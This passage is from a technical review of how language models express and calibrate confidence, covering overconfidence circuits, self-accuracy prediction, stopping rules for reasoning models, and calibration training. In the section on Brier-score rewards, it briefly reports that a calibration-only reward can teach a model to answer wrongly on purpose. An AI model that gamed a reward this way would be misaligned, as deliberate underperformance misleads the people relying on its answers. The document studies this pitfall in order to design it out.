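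The findings weaken the objection by Vandeventer and colleagues that stated confidence is only an imitation of how people talk, because the rating depends on something the network computes from the answer before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that this signal is richer than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

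### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They studied two assistants with 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the preference for high ratings just before the model wrote one:

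preference = average logit of high ratings − average logit of low ratings

The high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low ones were six numbers from 0 to 30. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured the preference again. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the preference and traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference.

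A small circuit accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between the network's parts eliminated 74% to 79% of it. At least eight of the ten most important parts were the same for different sets of questions. Shifting the activations of those ten parts reduced the ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But the shift is the same for every question, so it doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find, and Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC that would settle this.

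A control experiment on Qwen suggests that the circuit does not respond to falsehood. The researchers replaced the wrong answers with different kinds of text, as in this example, where the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
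| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered the preference for high ratings by about the same amount. In these cases, the circuit raises confidence in the answer the model gave, whether or not the alternative is true. Kim and Kang found a weaker version of this effect in small assistants, which stated slightly more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's.

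*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence matches its choice between committing to an answer and opting out better than it matches whether the answer is right. Some models also appear to act on their confidence. In 1,000 trials described in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the 27-billion-weight Gemma was more likely to abstain when its confidence, measured in an earlier phase, was lower. It usually answered when that confidence was above about 39%, even if it was more likely to be wrong than right.

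### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Models may fail to report their accuracy only because nobody has trained them to. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers trained extra weights inside each network as well as a probe, so the training changed the model itself.

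They tested the models on topics they had left out of the training. Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation between the predictions and accuracy was 0.73. (Part of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers read the later predictions from a probe and not from the model's text.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the concentration of the model's answers:

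concentration = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the M options. Concentration runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. It resembles the entropy-based score that Lyu and colleagues computed from repeated samples. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | With accuracy | With concentration |
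|---|---|---|
| Medicine, specialties not in the training data | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, a type of problem not in the training data | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included both harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, which have less in common with the specialties in the training data. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine or academic subjects, the models' predictions also followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Across all ten models, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions resembled concentration.

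Training on marked answers can teach a model that it is good at addition and bad at multiplying large numbers. Yax and colleagues compare this knowledge to what an outside observer could learn from watching the model, and it helps only with similar questions. Concentration is available for any question, and the models learned to track it early in training. They weren't simply copying it from the softmax, because they could still track it when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network. With the probe there, the models largely lost the ability to track their accuracy on arithmetic.

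*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in models that process images. Training a model on its past accuracy taught it roughly how accurate it was overall, but not which new kinds of task were hard for it. Two models trained on the results of a less accurate model underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 percentage points.

### Why consistent errors look like knowledge

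Like answer agreement, concentration misses errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct.

| Case | Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Leaning toward the right answer | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Guessing | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
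| Reliably wrong | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Concentration doesn't depend on which option is correct, so it has the same value for questions the model reliably gets right and questions it reliably gets wrong. Yax and colleagues saw this in their medical test, where Qwen3.5-9B predicted far too high an accuracy on many questions for which it almost always chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance.

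How useful concentration is depends on the kind of errors a model makes. Suppose a model reliably gets 80 of 100 questions right, guesses on 15, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 5. Concentration identifies the 15 guesses and misses only the 5 consistent errors. If the model instead never guesses and is consistently wrong on 20, concentration finds none of its errors.

Language models' activations carry a partial signal of whether an answer is correct, so the claim that they have no certainty check is too broad. In Gemma, a signal formed before the model is asked to rate its confidence affects the rating it gives. But such a signal doesn't necessarily affect the output, and a high reading may mean only that the model would give the same answer again.

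Some errors can't be detected from a model's activations. Suppose every text in the training data gives the same wrong date for a battle. If that date had been right, the training data would have been the same, and so would the network and its activations. A probe that reads only the activations therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error takes information from outside the model, such as a reliable document or an answer someone has already checked.

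## Can a reasoning model tell when to stop?

A reasoning model writes until it generates a marker that ends its reasoning, then gives its answer. Like the end-of-sequence token, this marker doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete or correct. Models often generate it too early or too late. A program that monitors the reasoning can sometimes pick a better stopping point, but confirming that the answer is right requires an outside check.

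### Choosing how much to compute

A standard transformer applies the same number of layers to every token. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 to produce the first digit of 2 + 2, and the same 80 for the first digit of 7,919 × 6,841. Written reasoning lets the model do more computation before it answers, because each token requires another pass through the layers, and later passes can use what the model wrote earlier. A thousand tokens of reasoning take 80,000 layer computations. The model can write more for the hard product than for the easy sum, so the length of its output determines how much computation the answer gets.

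Researchers tried to teach networks this choice long before reasoning models existed. Alex Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network process the same input several times before moving on. After each pass n, the network outputs a halting value hₙ between 0 and 1. It stops at the first pass N for which

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. If the values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after three passes. Its output is a weighted average of the three results. The first two have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the last gets the remainder, R = 0.2. Training adds a penalty proportional to N + R, here 3.2, so extra passes have to earn their cost in accuracy.

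N is a whole number, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it the same, and only R tells the training algorithm which way to adjust. PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, instead gives each pass a probability λₙ of being the last, if the network has got that far. Then

P(stop at pass n) = λₙ × (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

Training averages the prediction loss over all stopping points, so the loss changes smoothly with each λ. A second loss term keeps the distribution of stopping times close to one the designer chose.

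Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, apply a similar idea to a language model's individual tokens. If the model isn't ready to predict the next token, it can output "don't know". The program then inserts a pause token, which gives the network another pass. If dᵢ is the probability of "don't know" at step i, then 1 − dᵢ does the job of λᵢ, and the loss in the simplest case is

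−log Σᵢ P(stop at step i) × tᵢ

where tᵢ is the probability of the right token at step i. Suppose this probability is 0.3 at first, 0.6 after one pause and 0.7 after two, which is the limit. A model that says "don't know" with probability 0.8 and then 0.5 has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, compared with 0.3 if it always answers at once.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2B this way on web text. A version without extra passes needed three times as much training text to predict equally well. The model often signaled for more passes after plural nouns such as "patients", but never after "didn", where the next token is obvious. The best version had no penalty for delay, yet it didn't always signal for the maximum number of passes.

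The experiments saved no computation, however, because the program inserted three pauses after every token regardless of the model's output. "Don't know" only determined which step's prediction counted. It also means only that another pass would help predict the next token. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, a pause won't help it predict the date.

### Stopping too late and too early

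Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, give an example of a model that kept reasoning after it had found the answer. The task was to take the sequence 3, 15, 24, 48, …, which lists the multiples of 3 that are one less than a square, and find the remainder when its 1,994th term is divided by 1,000. A reasoning model with 70 billion weights reached the right answer, 63, at step 38, but then checked its work and didn't finish until step 48.

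Those ten steps wasted only computation, but extra reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares letting models finish reasoning with stopping them at the first point where they would have answered correctly. Stopping them there gives better results, so models sometimes reach the right answer and then abandon it. No real stopping rule could match this ideal one, because it requires the answer key. It would stop a model that considered four options in turn at the right one every time, even if the model had no idea which was right.

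Another problem in the paper by Wu and colleagues shows the opposite danger, stopping too early. The task is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The number 20! has eight different prime factors, and all copies of each must go in the numerator or all in the denominator, since otherwise the fraction could be reduced. That gives 2⁸ = 256 fractions. Half of them are greater than 1, so the answer is 128, but a model that stops before this last step answers 256.

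Too little reasoning can make a model much less accurate. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 46% of the time when told to answer directly, and 74% when told to try several approaches and check its work.

Forcing a model to continue doesn't reliably help either. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) examines a method that adds the word "Wait" when a model is about to finish. On two sets of mathematics problems, the extra reasoning raised the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. The paper attributes most of the early accuracy gains to this randomness, not to better reasoning.

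The length of a response helps predict whether it is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. Length worked about as well in models without reasoning training, because harder problems take longer to answer. But cutting a response short doesn't make the problem easier. Length was also the signal that transferred worst to other kinds of question, so a limit that suits one test may be wrong for another.

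### Stopping once the answer has settled

Wu and colleagues designed a rule that stops a model's reasoning when more of it is unlikely to change the answer. They split the model's complete reasoning on 500 hard mathematics and science questions into steps and made the model answer after each step. They then trained a linear probe, like those that predict correctness, to estimate from the model's activations whether each early answer would match its final answer.

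The probe's score needs a threshold, and they chose it with 450 other questions. They started with a high threshold, which stops late, and counted the failures, meaning the questions where stopping early changed the outcome. For a tolerated failure rate ε and n questions, they computed

p = P(a binomial count with n trials and probability ε is no larger than the number of failures)

This is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were ε. If p was at most ε, they accepted the threshold and tried a lower one. When a threshold didn't pass, they returned to the previous one. (One sentence in the paper reverses which thresholds are valid, but the procedure works as described here.) These invented figures use ε = 0.1 and n = 450, so a true failure rate of 10% would give 45 failures on average.

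| Threshold | Failures | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | below 0.001 | Accept and try a lower one |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.01 | Accept and try a lower one |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.24 | Stop and use 0.8 |

Forty failures in 450 is a rate of 8.9%, which is below the limit but could easily happen by chance if the true rate were 10%.

The procedure guarantees, with probability at least 1 − ε, that the failure rate on new questions is no more than ε. This holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the 450. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the full-length answer, so if the complete reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the rule can succeed by giving the same wrong answer sooner. A probe for correctness was overconfident, partly because the test included problems the model couldn't solve at any length.

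In the sequence example, the probe's score was 0.72 when the model first reached 63. It fell to 0.48 while the model checked, and rose to 0.99 at step 41, when the model reached 63 again. Stopping at the first score above 0.9 would have skipped the last seven steps.

On 50 new questions from the same collection, the rule cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. On three other tests of mathematics and science, it cut them by at most 20%, and in the worst case it did no better than a fixed token limit. On one of these tests, GPQA Diamond, it mostly shortened long reasoning and attempts that would have failed anyway.

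### Stopping when a question can't be answered

Some questions can't be answered, such as a word problem that leaves out a necessary number. Reasoning models often write that something is missing and then answer anyway. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of such questions. On average, the models abstained on only 0.5% to 9% of the questions, depending on the set.

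To address this, the researchers compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about unanswerable questions. A program counts these phrases every 250 tokens and ends the reasoning if there are too many. It can then abstain or ask the user for the missing information. Setting the threshold requires only examples of the model's reasoning on answerable questions.

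Their first rule treats the phrases as a renewal process, a sequence of events separated by random gaps. Suppose the gaps on answerable questions have a mean of μ tokens and a variance of σ². After t tokens with N phrases, the test statistic is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

On a long answerable question, Z should roughly follow the standard normal distribution. If the gaps between phrases have a mean and standard deviation of 200 tokens, we expect 5 phrases after 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so each check must be stricter. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% over ten checks, each check can have a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%, which puts the limit for Z at 2.57. At 1,000 tokens, the program lets the model continue if it has produced 10 phrases (Z = 2.24) but stops it at 11 (Z = 2.68).

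The 5% is only approximate. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes independent gaps and the correction assumes independent checks, and neither assumption holds for a model's reasoning. They also have to guess the number of checks in advance, using the median length of the answerable examples.

Their second rule has an exact guarantee. At each check, the program divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens. For each of n answerable questions, the researchers record the highest density reached at any check. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

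k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With 99 questions and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest. If a new answerable question comes from the same source, its highest density is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those are above the threshold. The chance of halting too early is therefore at most 5%, however the phrases are spaced. This is an application of conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from such rankings. Because the ranking uses each question's highest density, repeated checks need no separate correction.

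In *Think Just Enough* (2025), Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra of the research group Lossfunk stop the reasoning when the entropy of the token probabilities falls below a threshold, which they set separately for each model from a few examples. They report using 25% to 50% less computation without losing accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested a different entropy measure, computed over possible answers, with the same ranking method as their own density rule. Each cell in the table gives the share of answerable questions a rule wrongly halted, then the share of unanswerable ones it halted. All the rules used thresholds from GSM8K, and GSM-MC is the test most like it.

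| Stopping rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 4.5%, 32% | 0.6%, 9% | 20.7%, 62% | 12.9%, 40% |
| Entropy over answers | 4.8%, 45% | 1.3%, 15% | 19.4%, 55% | 2.6%, 15% |
| Renewal test | 3.8%, 70% | 2.9%, 47% | 1.1%, 71% | 0.8%, 66% |
| Highest phrase density | 5.4%, 71% | 5.5%, 49% | 3.2%, 73% | 2.6%, 75% |

The two phrase rules detected far more unanswerable questions than entropy did, and raised few false alarms even on unfamiliar tests. They cut token use on unanswerable questions by 38% to 70%. Both did worst on UMWP, where many models finished before the first check at 250 tokens.

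A linear probe trained to detect unanswerable questions generalized less well to new material. On Qwen3-14B, it wrongly halted 6% of answerable questions in GSM-MC but 41% in the mathematics part of MMLU, where the renewal test halted 1.5%. The phrase rules, however, work only if the model writes down its doubts, so a model that confidently reasons its way to "Sydney" would trigger neither rule.

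### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning could improve a model's stated confidence by exposing errors, or inflate it by adding arguments for a wrong answer. The largest comparison supports the first possibility. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion weights, against versions without reasoning on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

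| Pair of models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

Accuracy hardly rose, and in the last pair it fell, so better answers can't explain the better calibration. The count of 33 may be slightly off because the paper's tables list identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in reasoning mode, and one set is probably a copying error.

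The models in a pair also differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Yoon and colleagues therefore interrupted the reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models wrote more, but the other models showed no such improvement. In one example, the model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out. Calibration got significantly worse when the researchers removed this kind of exploration of alternatives from the reasoning.

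On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues likewise found that overconfidence rose less steeply with difficulty in the reasoning models (a slope of 0.17) than in the chat models (0.73). A slope of 0 would mean that the models fully adjusted their confidence for difficulty.

Hiremath and Hiremath argue instead that beyond some point, more reasoning makes a model overconfident. They propose that the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis and that all later tokens reinforce it. They tested this with 47 trick questions and four instructions. The average confidence in this table is their reported accuracy plus their reported overconfidence.

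| Instruction to Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence in points | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Reason briefly | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Reason step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The ECE figures can't be right if they describe the same answers. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the ECE in the first row should be at least 0.493. The overconfidence figures are more plausible, but they show the opposite of what the paper's title says, because overconfidence halved between the first instruction and the last. Confidence was near its maximum from the start, and accuracy rose toward it. The theory also assumes that the first hypothesis determines whether the answer is right,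 which fits poorly with a 28-point gain in accuracy. Only 42% of the responses in the whole study could be scored.

Better evidence of overconfidence comes from *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), which looks at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increase means the models became more confident in their wrong answers. But this selection excludes every question that models got right after reasoning longer. Suppose more reasoning raises accuracy on 100 questions from 50% to 70% and average confidence from 80% to 85%. Overconfidence then falls from 30 points to 15, even if confidence rises on the 30 questions that stay wrong.

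A reasoning model sometimes makes mistakes because it never learned the relevant fact, and longer reasoning can't supply it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, reasoned for longer about a factual question. It first expressed doubt, then invented details that supported one another, and ended with a confident wrong answer. Across questions, longer reasoning led to more attempted answers and more false ones.

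*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports that overconfidence grows with the amount of reasoning, but its models had to predict how much confidence climate scientists had placed in published statements. The result therefore concerns the models' assessment of the evidence rather than their confidence in their own answers. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, though a search may find the original statement with its confidence label.

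The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. In tests of models that process images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities worse calibrated, as happens when the final answer only repeats what the reasoning already concluded. Agreement among repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma 3 4B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.397 to 0.513 for token probability and fell from 0.521 to 0.268 for agreement.

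### Verifiers as halting conditions

For some tasks, a program can check each answer and stop when one is correct. For example, it can generate proofs until one passes Lean's proof checker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, this takes 20 attempts on average, and the chance that 60 attempts all fail is about 4.6%. Without a checker, 60 attempts would still include about three correct proofs on average, but the program would have no way to identify them.

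The checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't tell the program when to give up. If no attempt passes, the statement may be false or its proof may be beyond the model, so the program still needs a limit on time or tokens. Test suites for code provide a weaker guarantee, because a program that passes 100 tests may fail on an input that none of them covers. Most everyday questions, such as who deserves credit for an idea or whether a symptom is serious, have no such checker.

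Some of the mathematical results that OpenAI released from one of its models in October 2026 have Lean proofs, so a reader doesn't need to know how confident the model was or how long it reasoned. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and a mathematician has to check those arguments.

Even a Lean proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not be the intended one. The twin prime conjecture is that above every number N there is a number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone writes by mistake that above every N there is a p such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any even number p greater than both N and 2 satisfies this, because p isn't prime and an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the conjecture would still be open. Someone who understands the conjecture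 therefore has to read the formal statement and check that it means the same thing.

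## Can confidence scores be corrected and then used for decisions?

Most questions have no proof checker, so someone deciding whether to act on an answer often has only a confidence score. If the scores don't match how often the answers are right, a developer can correct them using answers already marked right or wrong, or train the model to state more accurate scores. Both methods work well on questions like the marked ones and less reliably on others.

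### Correcting scores after the fact

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 64 of them are right. The simplest correction, histogram binning, groups answers with similar scores into bins and replaces each score with the fraction of graded answers in its bin that are right, so 0.9 becomes 0.64. This method needs many graded answers in every bin. Other methods need fewer because they fit a curve to all the scores at once.

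Platt scaling first converts a confidence p to its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Then

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

A program chooses a and b to minimize the log loss on the marked answers. Guo and colleagues apply the formula to a network's logits without changing the network.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number, T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling without the shift, so a = 1/T and b = 0. For a question with several options, the program divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. It picks the T that minimizes the log loss on held-out data, as *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) explains. The formula is the same as for sampling text, but here the temperature changes the reported confidence but not the answer.

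The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.197 and those of 0.64 are 0.575, so a temperature of 2.197/0.575 = 3.82 corrects the 100 answers. Suppose the model also gives some answers a confidence of 0.6, and 30% of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Right | Temperature of 3.82 | Platt scaling, a = 0.79, b = −1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of 0.6 to 0.30. It divides the log-odds by a positive number, so positive log-odds stay positive and the confidence stays above 0.5. Platt scaling can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

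Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the confidence score rises, without assuming a particular curve. If nine of ten answers with a score of 0.62 are right but only five of ten with a score of 0.78 are, it gives both groups a corrected score of 0.70, because 14 of the 20 answers are right.

Ma and colleagues tried these corrections on the answer-token probabilities of small open models. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

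| Model and test | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |

About 50 marked answers were enough to improve the confidence scores substantially, and the hard test needed fewer than the easy ones. A model that gets 96% of an easy test right makes only about two errors in 50 answers, which is too few to measure its overconfidence well.

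### Why a correction doesn't find the errors

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that preserves their order doesn't change it. In the example, all 100 answers scored 0.9 become 0.64, so the score still doesn't separate the 64 right answers from the 36 wrong ones.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it maps some different scores to the same value. It can never rank a right answer above a wrong one that originally scored higher.

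Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when the questions have several options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that it preserves the ranking of predictions, but this applies only to the options within one question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to its answer on a two-option question and 0.80 to its answer on a four-option question, with the rest spread evenly. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.60 and 0.54, so the second answer now ranks below the first. The new ranking may be better or worse for finding errors, because the temperature was chosen to reduce log loss.

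### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can change the order of the scores as well as their scale. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

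p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7, 0.45 when it states 0.9 and 0.40 when it states 1. The other term, p², is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gains by choosing the best answer it has.

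The y in the formula is needed to keep a model from answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns at most −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only calibration can teach a model to do this. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the problem back, even if the y stays. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

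The researchers trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make some hard or impossible to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
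|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was at chance level, as we would expect if it stated near certainty every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model may still state high confidence in several contradictory answers.

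With mathematics as the training data instead, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 outside mathematics. The separate classifier matched the new reward's ECE on mathematics and had a better AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67), but it requires running a second large model.

The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding a written analysis of uncertainty to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

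### Training needs examples of low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training. If a model writes a particular number i with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that number's logit is

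πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the average Brier reward for writing that number and ū is the average over all the numbers the model might write. These rewards differ by at most 1. If the model writes "0.3" once in a thousand responses, the signal is therefore at most 0.001, even if 0.3 is exactly right.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and compared its results on an easier and a harder mathematics test. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

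Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of training on example responses before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target:

target = ½ × share of the 50 responses that are right + ½ × y

If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the confidence target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the model's success rate on the question. Since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. They train the model on the confidence targets for all these responses, but train it to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

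They trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other questions, ECE | Other questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier reward alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
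| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination was best in every column, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports lower ECE and higher AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods it tried. CalibSFT alone, however, made the ranking of answers worse outside mathematics. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that training on marked answers mainly teaches a model how accurate it is on familiar kinds of question.

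Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid waiting for the model to write a rare number. Their method reads the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each number i from 0 to 100 and computes the average penalty:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of two in three. The researchers trained three small assistants on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The table's figures for the other tests (GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA) are plain averages.

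| Model | HotpotQA, ECE | Other tests, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

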